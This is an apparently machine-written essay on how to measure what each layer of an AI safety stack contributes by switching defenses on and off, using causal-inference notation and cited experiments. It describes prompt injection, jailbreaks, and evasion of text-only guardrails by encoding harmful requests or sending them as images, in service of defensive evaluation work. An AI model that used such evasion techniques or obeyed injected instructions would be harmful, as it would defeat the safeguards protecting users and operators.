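# Measuring what a safety defense contributes by switching it on and off

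## What it means to ablate a safety defense

Companies that offer AI systems to the public protect them with several defenses at once. A defense here is any measure meant to stop a system from behaving harmfully or helping someone misuse it. Examples include training a model to refuse, filtering incoming messages, and restricting which files an assistant may open. People who build, run or buy such systems want to know how much each defense contributes. The usual way to find out, called ablation, is to switch one defense off or replace it, attack the system again, and credit the defense with the change in the result.

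The result of an ablation depends heavily on what else was running, so the same defense can look indispensable in one test and nearly worthless in another, even when both tests are done correctly.

### One request through four defenses

Take an office assistant built on a large language model, able to read a company's mail and send messages. An employee asks it to summarize a supplier's invoice. Somebody outside the company has hidden a sentence in the invoice that orders the assistant to mail the customer list to a stranger. This is a prompt injection: text planted where the model will read it and worded to pass for an instruction. (In a jailbreak, the other common attack, users themselves word a request so as to get past the model's refusals.)

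An input filter checks the request first. It is often a small classifier that scores text and blocks anything above a threshold. The filter can stop the hidden sentence only if it scores the text containing it. The first layer in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Saleem et al., 2026) screens only the user's message, so it misses instructions hidden in a retrieved document.

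The model comes next. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and, ideally, to ignore instructions inside a document. If that training fails, the model drafts a reply and a tool call, which is a machine-readable instruction to send the mail. An output classifier screens the reply and can withhold it. Finally, a permission check blocks the tool call if it breaks rules about what the assistant may do, such as a rule that an employee must approve mail to outside addresses.

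The filter, the classifier and the permission check are guardrails, meaning defenses placed around a model. Together with the safety training, they make up the stack. The customer list leaks only if all four fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that developers rarely state the reasoning behind such stacks, which is that one detector may catch what another misses.

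Real safety stacks vary. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta uses in production, with a jailbreak detector, an auditor that inspects an agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking, and a scanner for insecure code. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that also surveys how the big laboratories screen traffic, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a slower reasoning model should assess. Some guardrails steer the answer instead of blocking it. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that can trigger extra instructions to the model in the middle of a conversation.

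### Attack success rate and configurations

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts judged to have achieved the attacker's goal. A grader, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another model, decides whether each answer was harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the success criteria that a tester cares about from the grader used in their place, which is often a poor substitute.

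The attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count a harmful goal as reached if any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. They sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model. The success rate was 58% with 5 tries per request, 83% with 15, and 98% with 80. Subtracting one attack success rate from another makes sense only when the tester computed both in the same way.

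A configuration is one choice of which defenses are on and which are off. With *n* defenses there are 2ⁿ configurations, so four defenses give sixteen. Every on/off result compares at least two configurations, and its meaning depends on which ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers, one on the input and one on the output, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% was measured on a model that still had its safety training, so it isn't the success rate against a model with no defenses. Because the comparison switches both classifiers together, the 81.6-point drop is their combined effect, which can't be divided between them using those two numbers alone.

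Two comparisons are especially common for a single defense. The add-one-in effect is the fall in attack success when a tester adds the defense to an undefended system. The leave-one-out effect is the rise in attack success when a tester removes the defense from the full stack of defenses.

### Where the method comes from, and what rests on it

Ablation is older than machine learning. Neuroscientists damage a region of an animal's brain and observe which behaviors suffer, then assume that the region helps produce those behaviors. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on explaining neural networks, treats ablation as the same kind of intervention. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. His problem was that engineers had designed each component of a system but still could not tell what it did for the whole.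 Later, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reported experiments that damaged trained networks to learn how they organize knowledge.

According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), machine learning researchers often run ablations after the fact to justify a design by showing that a new module brings a measurable gain. This practice is awkward for safety defenses because a developer who wants every layer to look worthwhile can usually find a comparison in which it does.

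Decisions about defenses depend on these measurements because each defense adds delay, uses computing power, and causes false refusals, in which the system fails to answer harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifiers raised compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Anthropic later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that screens both sides of an exchange. In tests with human attackers, this change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but added 50% to compute use, so the company put a first screen that uses little compute in front of it. Customers choosing between vendors' guardrails face a similar trade-off with less information.

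Developers also use such results in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example built around defenses against misuse. If a safety case includes the claim that the other defenses hold even without the filter, some version of a leave-one-out test has to support that claim.

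### One defense with two values

Suppose a system has two guardrails, an input filter F and an output classifier G. A tester runs all four on/off combinations and gets these invented results.

| Filter F | Classifier G | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 80% |
| on | off | 20% |
| off | on | 20% |
| on | on | 15% |

Adding defense F when no other defense is on cuts attack success from 80% to 20%, so its add-one-in effect is 60 points. Removing F while the other defenses stay on raises attack success from 15% to 20%, so its leave-one-out effect is 5 points, and both figures are correct.

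Suppose a tester replays the same 100 attacks each time, and each guardrail blocks the same ones whether or not the other is on. Eighty attacks succeed against the bare system. F stops 60 of them, G stops 60, and the two together stop 65. Either guardrail alone would therefore stop 60 + 60 − 65 = 55 of the same attacks. Only F stops another 5, only G stops 5 more, and 15 get past both. The measured contribution of F is 60 attacks when G is off but only 5 when G is on, because G already stops the other 55.

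The 60-point figure is relevant to an operator who has no defenses and is thinking of buying F, and the 5-point figure to one who already runs both F and G and wonders whether F is worth its running cost. F's "real" contribution therefore depends on which operator is asking. Averaging over the two orders of addition gives F and G 32.5 points each, for a total of 65, but that average doesn't match either operator's situation.

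The small figure is more dangerous to misread. In leave-one-out tests, switching off either F or G alone would raise attack success by 5 points. An operator who concluded that neither did much and switched off both would raise it from 15% to 80%.

Published measurements show that a defense's contribution depends on which other defenses are already on. In tests by Luo and Han on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the relative reduction in attack success, averaged over five attacks, was 54.0% with the small detector PromptGuard alone, 79.9% with the much larger WildGuard alone, and 86.7% with both. PromptGuard therefore adds 54.0 percentage points to the reduction when it is the only defense and 6.8 when WildGuard is already on. I would not drop PromptGuard based on the smaller figure alone, because it has about one-eightieth of WildGuard's parameters and adding it to WildGuard did not change the measured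 quality of ordinary answers.

A more extreme case comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which measured how often attacks made a model leak information it should have withheld. Neither an output filter alone nor the full set of defenses allowed any leaks. Without the filter, the remaining defenses allowed 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks. Removing the filter therefore raised the leak rate by about half a percentage point, and removing all the other defenses didn't raise it at all. A careless reader could conclude from these two results that none of the defenses is worth keeping.

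With three layers, the two effects can give different rankings of the layers. Saleem and colleagues tested every combination of their layers, and attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with all layers off and 11.3% of the time with all layers on.

| Layer | Points gained when added alone | Points lost when removed from the full stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1: screening the user's message | 27.2 | 11.1 |
| 2: labeling text by its source | 19.6 | 15.4 |
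| 3: auditing the output | 32.8 | 20.2 |

Layer 1 is the second most valuable layer by the first measure and the least valuable by the second. An operator who can run only two layers, and who has seen only the single-layer results, would pick layers 1 and 3 and get an attack success rate of 26.7%. Saleem and colleagues also tested pairs, so they could see that layers 2 and 3 together give a lower rate, 22.4%, and they recommend that pair.

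The paper also concludes that the layers' combined effect exceeds the sum of their individual contributions, but it doesn't define "contribution", and the claim depends on the definition. The claim is false if a contribution is what a layer achieves alone, which is how the paper reports individual reductions, because those add up to 79.6 points and the full stack achieves only 60.1. It holds only if a contribution is the effect lost when a layer is removed, because those figures add up to 46.7 points.

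### How common the method is

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 19 layered defenses against prompt injection. Sixteen of the evaluations measured what components contributed by removing or isolating them. Going by the paper's descriptions, about eight of these tested layers individually, four added layers cumulatively, three removed parts, and one, of the chatbot defense by Saleem and colleagues, tested every subset of layers.

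So the most common figure in this sample is closer to an add-one-in effect than to a leave-one-out effect, although "ablation" suggests removal. Cumulative testing mixes the two. In the invented example, adding F and then G credits F with 60 points and G with 5, and reversing the order swaps the credit.

The 19 papers are only part of the field. Twelve came from keyword searches and seven from a documented search with fixed criteria, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş say this was not a systematic review. One of the 19 describes their own earlier system. Still, the sample makes it hard to dismiss the practice as a quirk of a few authors. The same paper's experiment on a gateway for tool calls also shows that a defense's measured contribution can depend on what "off" means.

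Papers outside the sample also report removal tests. *AgentVisor* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, reports that the success rate of direct injections rises to 38.95% without one of the defense's checks, and calls that check the primary barrier. A buyer cannot tell from that result what the check would do in a different stack, because the figure comes from removing it from this one.

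### Interaction, adaptation and fixed test assets

All such tests share three difficulties. One is interaction, which means that a defense's effect depends on which other defenses are on. The invented example isolates this difficulty. In the simplest case, two defenses catch the same attacks, but one defense can also change the material that another has to judge. When Saleem and colleagues added layer 2 to layers 1 and 3, false refusals fell from 6.9% to 4.8%, even though the system now had more defenses. They attribute the drop to fewer injections reaching the output audit, but that cannot fully explain it, because they measured false refusals on harmless queries. More likely, the labels changed the model's replies, and the audit then flagged fewer of them.

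The count above used a fixed set of 100 attacks, written in advance and replayed unchanged against every configuration. A real attacker who learns that G is gone will write something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a prompt that defeats a filter based on how likely the prompt's wording is may not defeat a guard model. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well against undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a specific defense. A test with a fixed set measures a defense's effect on those attacks, which may be much larger than its effect on an adaptive attacker, who knows the configuration and changes the attack to suit it.

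Test assets are everything that a test reuses between configurations: the prompts, the target model, the grader, the thresholds and the software. Reusing them keeps the comparison fair, but any flaw in them affects every result, and repeating the test will not expose it. The choice of target model alone can limit the size of the effect. In pilot runs by Luo and Han, attacks on the strongest commercial models almost never succeeded, and if the undefended success rate is 2%, no added guardrail can lower it by more than 2 percentage points. They therefore measured the individual guardrails on older, weaker models. On two newer small models, PromptGuard and WildGuard together still cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%. Luo and Han did not repeat the single-guardrail tests there, so the split between 54.0 and 6.8 is based on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

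## Choosing the effect to measure

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Asking what a filter contributes doesn't specify the estimand, so in the invented example, filter F could be worth 60 points to one operator and 5 to another without either tester making a mistake. An evaluator has to choose the estimand before running the test, and the statistical theory of cause and effect provides a notation for specifying it.

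### The same attack with the defense on and off

For an attempt *u* to attack a system, let Y₁(*u*) be 1 if the attack would succeed with the defense on and 0 if it would fail, and let Y₀(*u*) be the same with the defense off. These two values are the attempt's potential outcomes. The defense's effect on the attempt is Y₀(*u*) − Y₁(*u*), which equals 1 when the defense stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. The average effect over many attempts is the attack success rate with the defense off minus the rate with it on.

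The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and Donald Rubin made it the basis of a general theory in the 1970s. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, pointed out that under this theory the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, which people who test defenses often forget. A claim that a filter prevents 30% of attacks is incomplete without the alternative that would run in its place, such as no filter, last year's filter, or the same filter with a looser threshold.

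Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't also spend that year on the old one. Holland points out that comparing a room before and after someone flicks a light switch shows the switch's effect only if we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been flickering all evening, we couldn't safely assume that. The comparison requires the "off" result to be the same whenever we measure it, and the first measurement to leave the unit unchanged for the second.

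A tester can restore a saved copy of a system and send the same prompt twice, but a language model may still respond differently. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) happened to measure this variation in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, because one defense they tested does nothing when a request has no image attached, so running it on text-only attacks repeated the undefended test. Depending on the model and the type of attack, the verdict on whether the attack succeeded changed for 0 to 28 of 100 prompts, even though the researchers had set every model to choose its most likely next word. The overall success rate never moved by more than 7 percentage points. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence about a defense, but an average over a hundred is usable. Success rates for one unchanged configuration also differed by up to 10 percentage points between collection days, which is a good reason to run the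 "on" and "off" tests in the same period.

Leaving the system unchanged is harder when it has a memory. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, attacked an AI agent that refused all 20 attempts. After Han planted a record of an earlier successful attack in the agent's memory, 35% of attempts succeeded. A tester who attacks such an agent with its defense off, then on, without clearing the memory in between may blame the defense for attacks that succeeded because of the first round.

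### Which assumptions a security test strains

The difference between results with the defense on and off can be interpreted as the defense's causal effect if nothing else changes along with the defense, "on" and "off" each refer to one specific configuration, and the defense's setting for one attempt doesn't affect the result of another.

A tester who replays a fixed set of attacks can usually keep everything except the defense the same. This is harder with live traffic. If an operator switches a filter on during a wave of attacks and off afterwards, the two periods will have different attackers, so the comparison won't isolate the filter's effect. Random assignment, which solves this problem in medicine, works better here by account than by request. If each request is assigned at random, an attacker who retries will eventually reach the system with its filter off. Assigning whole accounts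 avoids this as long as attackers don't open several.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists the other two conditions separately and notes that Rubin combined them in 1980 as the "stable unit treatment value assumption". *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes Rubin's 1986 wording, which requires a unit's outcome under a treatment to be the same no matter how the treatment was assigned or what treatments the other units received.

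Epidemiologists have argued for years about what counts as a well-defined treatment. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the example of obesity. Exercise and liposuction can bring people to the same weight but affect their risk of dying differently, so on a strict view "the deaths caused by obesity" is not a well-defined number. The article objects that this view would stop researchers from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes.

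The dispute carries over to AI systems quite directly. An operator can switch off an input filter in a settings file. Safety training is more like obesity: the tester can only substitute a different model, perhaps a copy from before the training or one that somebody has since retrained to comply, and the substitutes will behave differently. It is reasonable to believe that safety training prevents harm without having a precise contrast in mind. Anyone who attaches a number of percentage points to it, though, should name the substitute. (Guardrails raise a milder form of the problem, which the next section takes up.)

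"On" can be ambiguous too. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes how researchers define a treatment as one thing when it comes in several versions, so that the same individual has more than one potential outcome under it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* warns that an effect measured that way may carry over to new settings in ways that are hard to predict. In the case below, the laboratory version of a defense differed from the version customers would get.

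Security tests are most likely to violate the last condition. In the textbook violation, vaccinating one person against an infectious disease also protects the neighbors. Attack attempts affect each other through the attacker, who learns from each refusal and rewords the next try, so the outcome of the tenth attempt depends on whether the filter was on for the previous nine. With *N* attempts, each made with the defense on or off, every attempt has 2ᴺ potential outcomes instead of two, or 1,024 when *N* is ten. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) gives this count for the general case.

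Some statisticians think this is manageable. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a blog post about a conference talk, endorses Spiegelman's view that researchers can now model such spillovers directly instead of assuming there are none. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) shows the first step, letting each unit's outcome depend on its own treatment and everyone else's. That approach suits epidemics better than attackers, because researchers can use data to estimate the pattern in which a virus spreads, while attackers change their pattern whenever doing so benefits them.

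An easier remedy is to enlarge the unit to an attacker's whole campaign against one configuration, with a fixed number of attempts. The outcome is whether any attempt succeeded. Attempts within a campaign can then influence each other freely. Luo and Han's way of counting successes, described earlier, already fits this definition. However, the sample is smaller, since 1,000 attempts become 50 campaigns of 20, and attackers who share prompts can still carry information between campaigns.

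### Matching the effect to the decision

With several defenses, the potential outcome depends on the setting of every defense. Y(*f*, *g*) is the potential outcome when the filter F is set to *f* and the classifier G is set to *g*, where 1 means on and 0 means off. E is the average over attempts.

In this notation, the leave-one-out effect, used to decide whether to drop F, is E[Y(0,1)] − E[Y(1,1)]. The add-one-in effect, used to decide whether to buy F, is E[Y(0,0)] − E[Y(1,0)]. Even without guardrails, the tested system includes a model with its own safety training, so the add-one-in effect will not hold for a buyer whose model refuses more or less than that one.

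The attacks are also part of the estimand. Holland observes that even a carefully estimated average effect may be irrelevant to the one unit somebody cares about. Attackers make this problem worse because they choose the unit. Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard, the text classifier that Luo and Han also tested, with Pixtral-12B, an open model that accepts images and refuses few harmful requests on its own. WildGuard cut attack success from 45% to 0% when harmful requests arrived as text, but only from 60% to 59% when the same requests arrived as pictures of text, which WildGuard cannot process.

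A tester who uses only text would report that WildGuard has an effect of 45 points, and one who uses text and pictures in equal numbers would report 23. An attacker who can choose the format picks pictures whether or not WildGuard is on. That attacker succeeds 60% of the time without WildGuard and 59% with it, so the effect of deploying it is 1 point.

Choosing between two formats is about the least an attacker could do in response, and a later section gives the general formula for attackers who respond. Their response matters when an operator removes a defense as well as when it buys one, so a leave-one-out test on last month's attacks may predict only the first few days after an operator drops F.

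The same definitions apply to a defense's unwanted effect on ordinary users. To measure it, an evaluator replaces attacks with harmless requests and attack success with false refusal. This effect also depends on the configuration and on the mix of requests.

### How many of the refusals come from the guardrail

A guardrail and the model behind it both refuse harmful requests, but evaluators often credit the guardrail with all of the system's refusals. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the guardrail's contribution from the model's.

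Their method requires no new runs. When a blocking guardrail rejects a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request, so no response can be both a block and a refusal by the model. The researchers counted blocks by searching stored responses for that exact sentence, and used a language model to count refusals among the rest. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all refusals.

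They applied this to WildGuard in front of Pixtral-12B and InternVL3-8B, another open model that accepts images. Each test used 100 harmful requests. In some tests they encoded the requests by rewriting each one as a programming or logic exercise to make its purpose less obvious. The share depended on the text WildGuard received.

| Text that reached WildGuard | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
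|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The encoded attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The requests were plain in the images but encoded in the text, so the top two rows differ in more than format. This hardly affects the zero, because WildGuard gets the same placeholder whatever the image contains. The researchers devised the analysis after collecting their first data, then registered predictions, which held on 20 further tests. A full repeat gave nearly the same counts.

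An ordinary results table would not show these differences. For requests in images, graders judged 100 of 100 responses to be refusals when InternVL3 had a guardrail that processes images, and 91 of 100 when it had a text-only guardrail. But the image-capable guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91.

The text-only guardrails produced these zeros because they made the same decision for every image, not because they were poor at detecting harm. Zhang and colleagues checked this by sending harmless requests as images, and the guardrails let all of those through as well. Better training on harmful text would therefore not help. The image-capable guardrail closed the gap, but it also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests sent as images, and 81 of 100 harmless requests chosen to look suspicious.

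The counting method works for guardrails that block, but not for a defense that rewrites the prompt, because that leaves no fixed sentence to count. It also requires knowing the guardrail's exact refusal text, which is trivial for an evaluator who runs the system but harder for an outside auditor.

### A defense that received the hidden request

The 99% row describes a situation that cannot happen in use, because an attacker encodes a request to keep the defense from seeing the plain version. A defense that had the plain version would have little left to detect. An evaluator has both versions, though, and can easily pass the wrong one to the defense. Zhang and colleagues say that the evaluation then "grants" the defense a text it would not otherwise have.

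WildGuard had a real benefit, but the error inflated it. Across four combinations of model and encoding, WildGuard cut attack success by 9 to 20 points compared with no guardrail when it received what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it received the plain requests.

The error accounted for most of the measured benefit of another defense, ECSO, which protects models that accept images. The model first answers normally and is then asked whether its answer was harmful. If it answers yes, it describes the attached image in words and answers again using the description in place of the image. Each prompt after the first answer includes the user's request, and in deployment the only request available is the encoded one.

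ECSO's extra steps run only if there is an image, so the researchers attached one unrelated to the request. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, attacks that disguised requests as programming tasks succeeded 68% of the time without the image. With the image attached and the plain request filled into ECSO's prompts, they succeeded 5% of the time, a fall of 63 points. When ECSO received the disguised request instead, the fall was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

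This comparison changes two things at once, since the image is present only when ECSO is active. The researchers therefore attached the image to undefended models too, and attack success changed by only −4 to +6 points. They had also collected results for the two versions months apart. When they repeated both in one campaign, the benefit with the encoded request was 11 points, still not significant. The figure of 3 points is therefore uncertain, but the large drop from 63 is well supported.

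The benefit also did not collapse in every case. The researchers scored seven combinations of hosted model and encoding both ways, and three had a significant benefit of 15 to 27 points with the encoded request. In one of those three, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct procedure gave a slightly larger benefit than the faulty one. On the two open models, ECSO had no significant benefit in any of four tests once it received only what the attacker sent.

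Zhang and colleagues expected the plain request to help at the step where the model judges its own answer. They tested this by inserting it into one prompt at a time. Adding it to the judging step made no measurable difference. Nearly all of the effect came from the last step, where the model writes its new answer, although they could show this only for the programming disguise. The effect therefore came from having the model answer a plain harmful request, which it recognized and refused, in place of the disguised one the attacker had sent, and not from better detection.

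In the language of potential outcomes, "ECSO on" had two versions: in one, ECSO read what the attacker sent, and in the other, it read the benchmark's record of the request. Only the first could be deployed. A stronger attacker would not have exposed the mistake, because the attacks were the same in both versions. The researchers traced the mistake to ECSO's reference code, which fills every step from one prompt field and so cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark has on record. They then inspected four other test programs and a widely used benchmark, which stores both versions of each request side by side without marking which is which. They found no published result that this mistake had inflated, so the evidence is that the mistake is easy to make, with one known instance.

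### When guardrail and model would both refuse

A guardrail's share of the refusals is not its causal effect. For a guardrail that either blocks a request or forwards it unchanged, the relation between the two is simple. Let B(*u*) be 1 if the guardrail blocks attempt *u*. An attack succeeds with the guardrail on only if the guardrail lets it through and it would have succeeded anyway:

Y₁(*u*) = (1 − B(*u*)) × Y₀(*u*), and therefore Y₀(*u*) − Y₁(*u*) = B(*u*) × Y₀(*u*).

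The average effect is thus the fraction of attempts that the guardrail blocks and that would otherwise have succeeded. Blocking an attempt that would have failed anyway increases the guardrail's share but not its effect. In each test where WildGuard received encoded attacks, it blocked 28 to 30 attempts and reduced successes by 9 to 20, so about 10 to 19 of the blocks did not change the outcome.

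Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. Suppose the guardrail would block a request and the model would also refuse it. Removing both lets the attack succeed, but removing only one of them doesn't change the outcome, so each has an effect of zero under Holland's definition.

Zhang and colleagues' tests with unencoded text show how large this can get. A guardrail's decision depends only on the text it receives, so Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, blocked the same 81 requests whichever of the two models it was protecting.

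| Guardrail and model | Blocks per 100 requests | Guardrail's share of refusals | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| WildGuard, Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |

InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 requests without help, so Llama Guard's 81 blocks did not measurably lower attack success. In front of Pixtral, which refused only 14 without help, the same 81 blocks lowered it by 36 points. Ranking guardrails by their share of refusals can give the opposite order from ranking them by their effect on attack success. Llama Guard produced 84% of the refusals with InternVL3 and had no effect on attack success, while WildGuard produced 41% of the refusals in one of the encoded tests with Pixtral and lowered attack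 success by 20 points.

Counting blocks is still useful. On InternVL3, Llama Guard's leave-one-out effect is close to zero for both text and images, but it blocks 81 text requests and no image requests. An operator would want to know this difference, which the leave-one-out effect doesn't show, because it means Llama Guard is a working backup for text but not for images. If the company later replaces InternVL3 with a model that refuses less, that backup will start to matter for text, and images will still have none.

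### Where to read the outcome

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on which step is graded, though every comparison so far has treated success as a single fact. In the office assistant described earlier, an injected instruction might cause the model to draft a message containing the customer list, and the permission check might then stop the message. A grader would record a successful attack if it examined the model's draft, but a failed one if it examined the outgoing mail. This choice determines which defenses can show an effect. If the grader examines the draft, the permission check will score zero however well it works, because it acts after the draft is written.

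Han designed an experiment around this problem. It paired three agent programs, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, with five commercial language models from Chinese companies. Another agent then sent malicious tasks to each pair. Han ran three versions of the attack 20 times each on all 15 pairs, for a total of 900 runs, recorded the traffic between program and model, and sorted the runs by how far the attack got.

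| What happened | What stopped the attack | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | Model | 451 (50.1%) |
| The model began the malicious part and then stopped by itself | Model | 124 (13.8%) |
| The model went through with it and the agent program blocked it | Agent program | 82 (9.1%) |
| The attack achieved its goal | Nothing | 243 (27.0%) |

An AI grader sorted each run twice. The two verdicts agreed in 806 cases, and a person settled the remaining 94.

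The attacks succeeded 49.9% of the time if success means that the model did not refuse outright, but 27.0% if it means that the attacker got what they wanted. The gap was widest for one version of the attack against the agent program OpenClaw running the model Kimi K2.7 Code. The model went along with the malicious task in all 20 runs, but no attack reached its goal, which Han credits to OpenClaw's own controls. An evaluator reading only the model's output would have counted all 20 runs as safety failures. Checking only for damage might have led them to credit the model instead of OpenClaw.

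With no successes in twenty runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%, by the 95% interval that Han uses. The pair also did not withstand all three versions of the attack; only one of the 15 pairs did, and it was a different one.

The stage at which an effect is measured can also reverse a ranking. The same models refused outright in 35% of runs inside OpenClaw and 46% inside Anthropic's Claude Code, so Claude Code ranks higher on refusals. But attacks achieved their goal in 24% of runs on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code. A company choosing between the two for protection against this attack should use the attack success rates, because it is harmed when attacks succeed. A developer trying to improve one of the programs also needs measurements from the intermediate stages to see where attacks get through.

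Han's table also gives a rough estimate of what the agent programs' controls contribute. If removing them changed nothing else, the 82 blocked attacks would presumably have succeeded, raising the success rate from 27.0% to 36.1%, a leave-one-out effect of 9 points. The controls stopped 25% of the 325 runs in which the model went through with the task. The 9-point effect is useful to an operator deciding whether to keep the controls, and the 25% figure to an engineer who wants to know how often they work when the model has failed. Han also found that models often tried another route after a block, which helps explain why the 25% figure is so low.

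One layer may stop an attack only because of another layer. The third agent program, Hermes, adds a notice to incoming tasks warning the model that the sender is untrusted. In one combination of model and attack, the model refused all 20 tasks that carried this warning, and Han's table lists those refusals as the model's. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording but kept the same model, 60% of the attacks succeeded.

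## Deciding what "off" means

Han could have deleted Hermes's warning instead of rewording it, and might then have measured a different figure. The same choice arises with every defense, and it matters most when one defense determines which inputs reach another.

### What disappears along with a stage

Many stacks work as cascades. A fast filter blocks obvious attacks, passes clearly harmless inputs, and forwards doubtful ones to a slower classifier. The classifier depends on two rules outside it, a routing rule that selects the inputs it receives and another that determines what happens to inputs that no stage has cleared. Deleting the classifier also removes the routing rule and may change how the system treats uncleared inputs. The effect that the ablation attributes to the classifier then includes the effects of these other changes.

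Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that researchers report as ablation.

| Operation | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the stage off, so that its inputs go elsewhere | What does the system lose without the stage and the rules that exist only because of it? |
| Substitution | Keeps the stage but overwrites every verdict with the same one, "malicious" or "benign" | How much do the stage's verdicts matter? |
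| Repair | Corrects a fault in the stage and changes nothing else | Does the system improve when the stage does? |
| Transplant | Puts a different, better classifier in the stage's place | Would the system benefit from a better classifier? |

Deleting a stage also requires deciding how the system handles the inputs that the stage would have judged. In fail-open deletion, the system treats them as allowed. In fail-closed deletion, they stay unresolved, and the system blocks them unless some other rule releases them. In fallback deletion, the system does whatever it is coded to do when the stage is unavailable.

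Commercial guardrails need such a rule for outages. Penserai's *llm guardrails* denies an action by default when the guardrail cannot be reached, though a setting can change this. Redpanda describes a gateway that rejects any request whose guardrail check it cannot complete. If a tester switched off either guardrail by stopping the service behind it and left the default in place, every attack would fail, but so would every harmless request. A tester who looked only at the attacks would conclude that the guardrail had been making the system less safe.

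### 674 decisions, or 135, or 12

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran all four operations on BARBICAN, a gateway that their research group built. It checks the inputs to an AI system's tool calls for injected instructions. The gateway scores each input using pattern rules and a layer that compares meanings, and it sends borderline cases to an arbitrator, a small neural classifier. It blocks any input the arbitrator labels "malicious", and also blocks those labeled "benign" unless further release conditions hold.

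The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The unmodified gateway caught 80.67% of the attacks and blocked 4.16% of the harmless prompts. Its result on every prompt matched an earlier recorded evaluation, which shows that the switches added for the experiment changed nothing by themselves. The arbitrator received 7,453 of the prompts.

| What the researchers did to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
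|---|---|
| Deleted it, fail-open | 674 |
| Deleted it, fail-closed | 135 |
| Deleted it, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Fixed every verdict at "malicious" | 12 |
| Fixed every verdict at "benign" | 140 |
| Repaired it | 55 |
| Replaced it with a stronger classifier | 16 |

(They ran the fail-closed deletion and the replacement on a second computer, where the unmodified gateway decided two of the 25,000 prompts differently.)

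The largest figure comes mostly from a change in the inputs' status. Fail-open deletion moved all 7,453 inputs from "unresolved" to "allowed". A later check on allowed inputs still blocked 6,767 of them, so 686 got through. The intact gateway had released 12 of those, so 674 decisions changed, 673 of them for the worse. A conventional ablation table would credit the arbitrator with catching those 673 attacks.

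With every one of the arbitrator's verdicts fixed at "malicious", the gateway blocked the 12 inputs it had previously released, all of them attacks. With every verdict fixed at "benign", it released those 12 and 140 more, again all attacks. The other 7,301 inputs stayed blocked in both cases. The arbitrator's verdicts could therefore affect only 152 inputs, and on those the arbitrator did slightly worse than a constant "malicious".

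The fallback figure equals the "malicious" figure because BARBICAN treats an unavailable arbitrator as if it had returned that verdict. The measured contribution of the same stage on the same prompts varies 56-fold depending on what "off" means.

### The most a stage can contribute

An invented example shows why no classifier could have done much better in that position. Suppose 100 inputs reach a stage, 90 attacks and 10 harmless. A "malicious" verdict always blocks the input. A "benign" verdict releases it only if a separate release rule also admits it, and that rule admits 16 of the attacks and 4 of the harmless inputs.

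| Verdicts | Inputs released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "malicious" | None | 90 |
| Always "benign" | 16 attacks, 4 harmless | 78 |
| Always right | 4 harmless | 94 |
| No stage, and every input allowed | All 100 | 10 |

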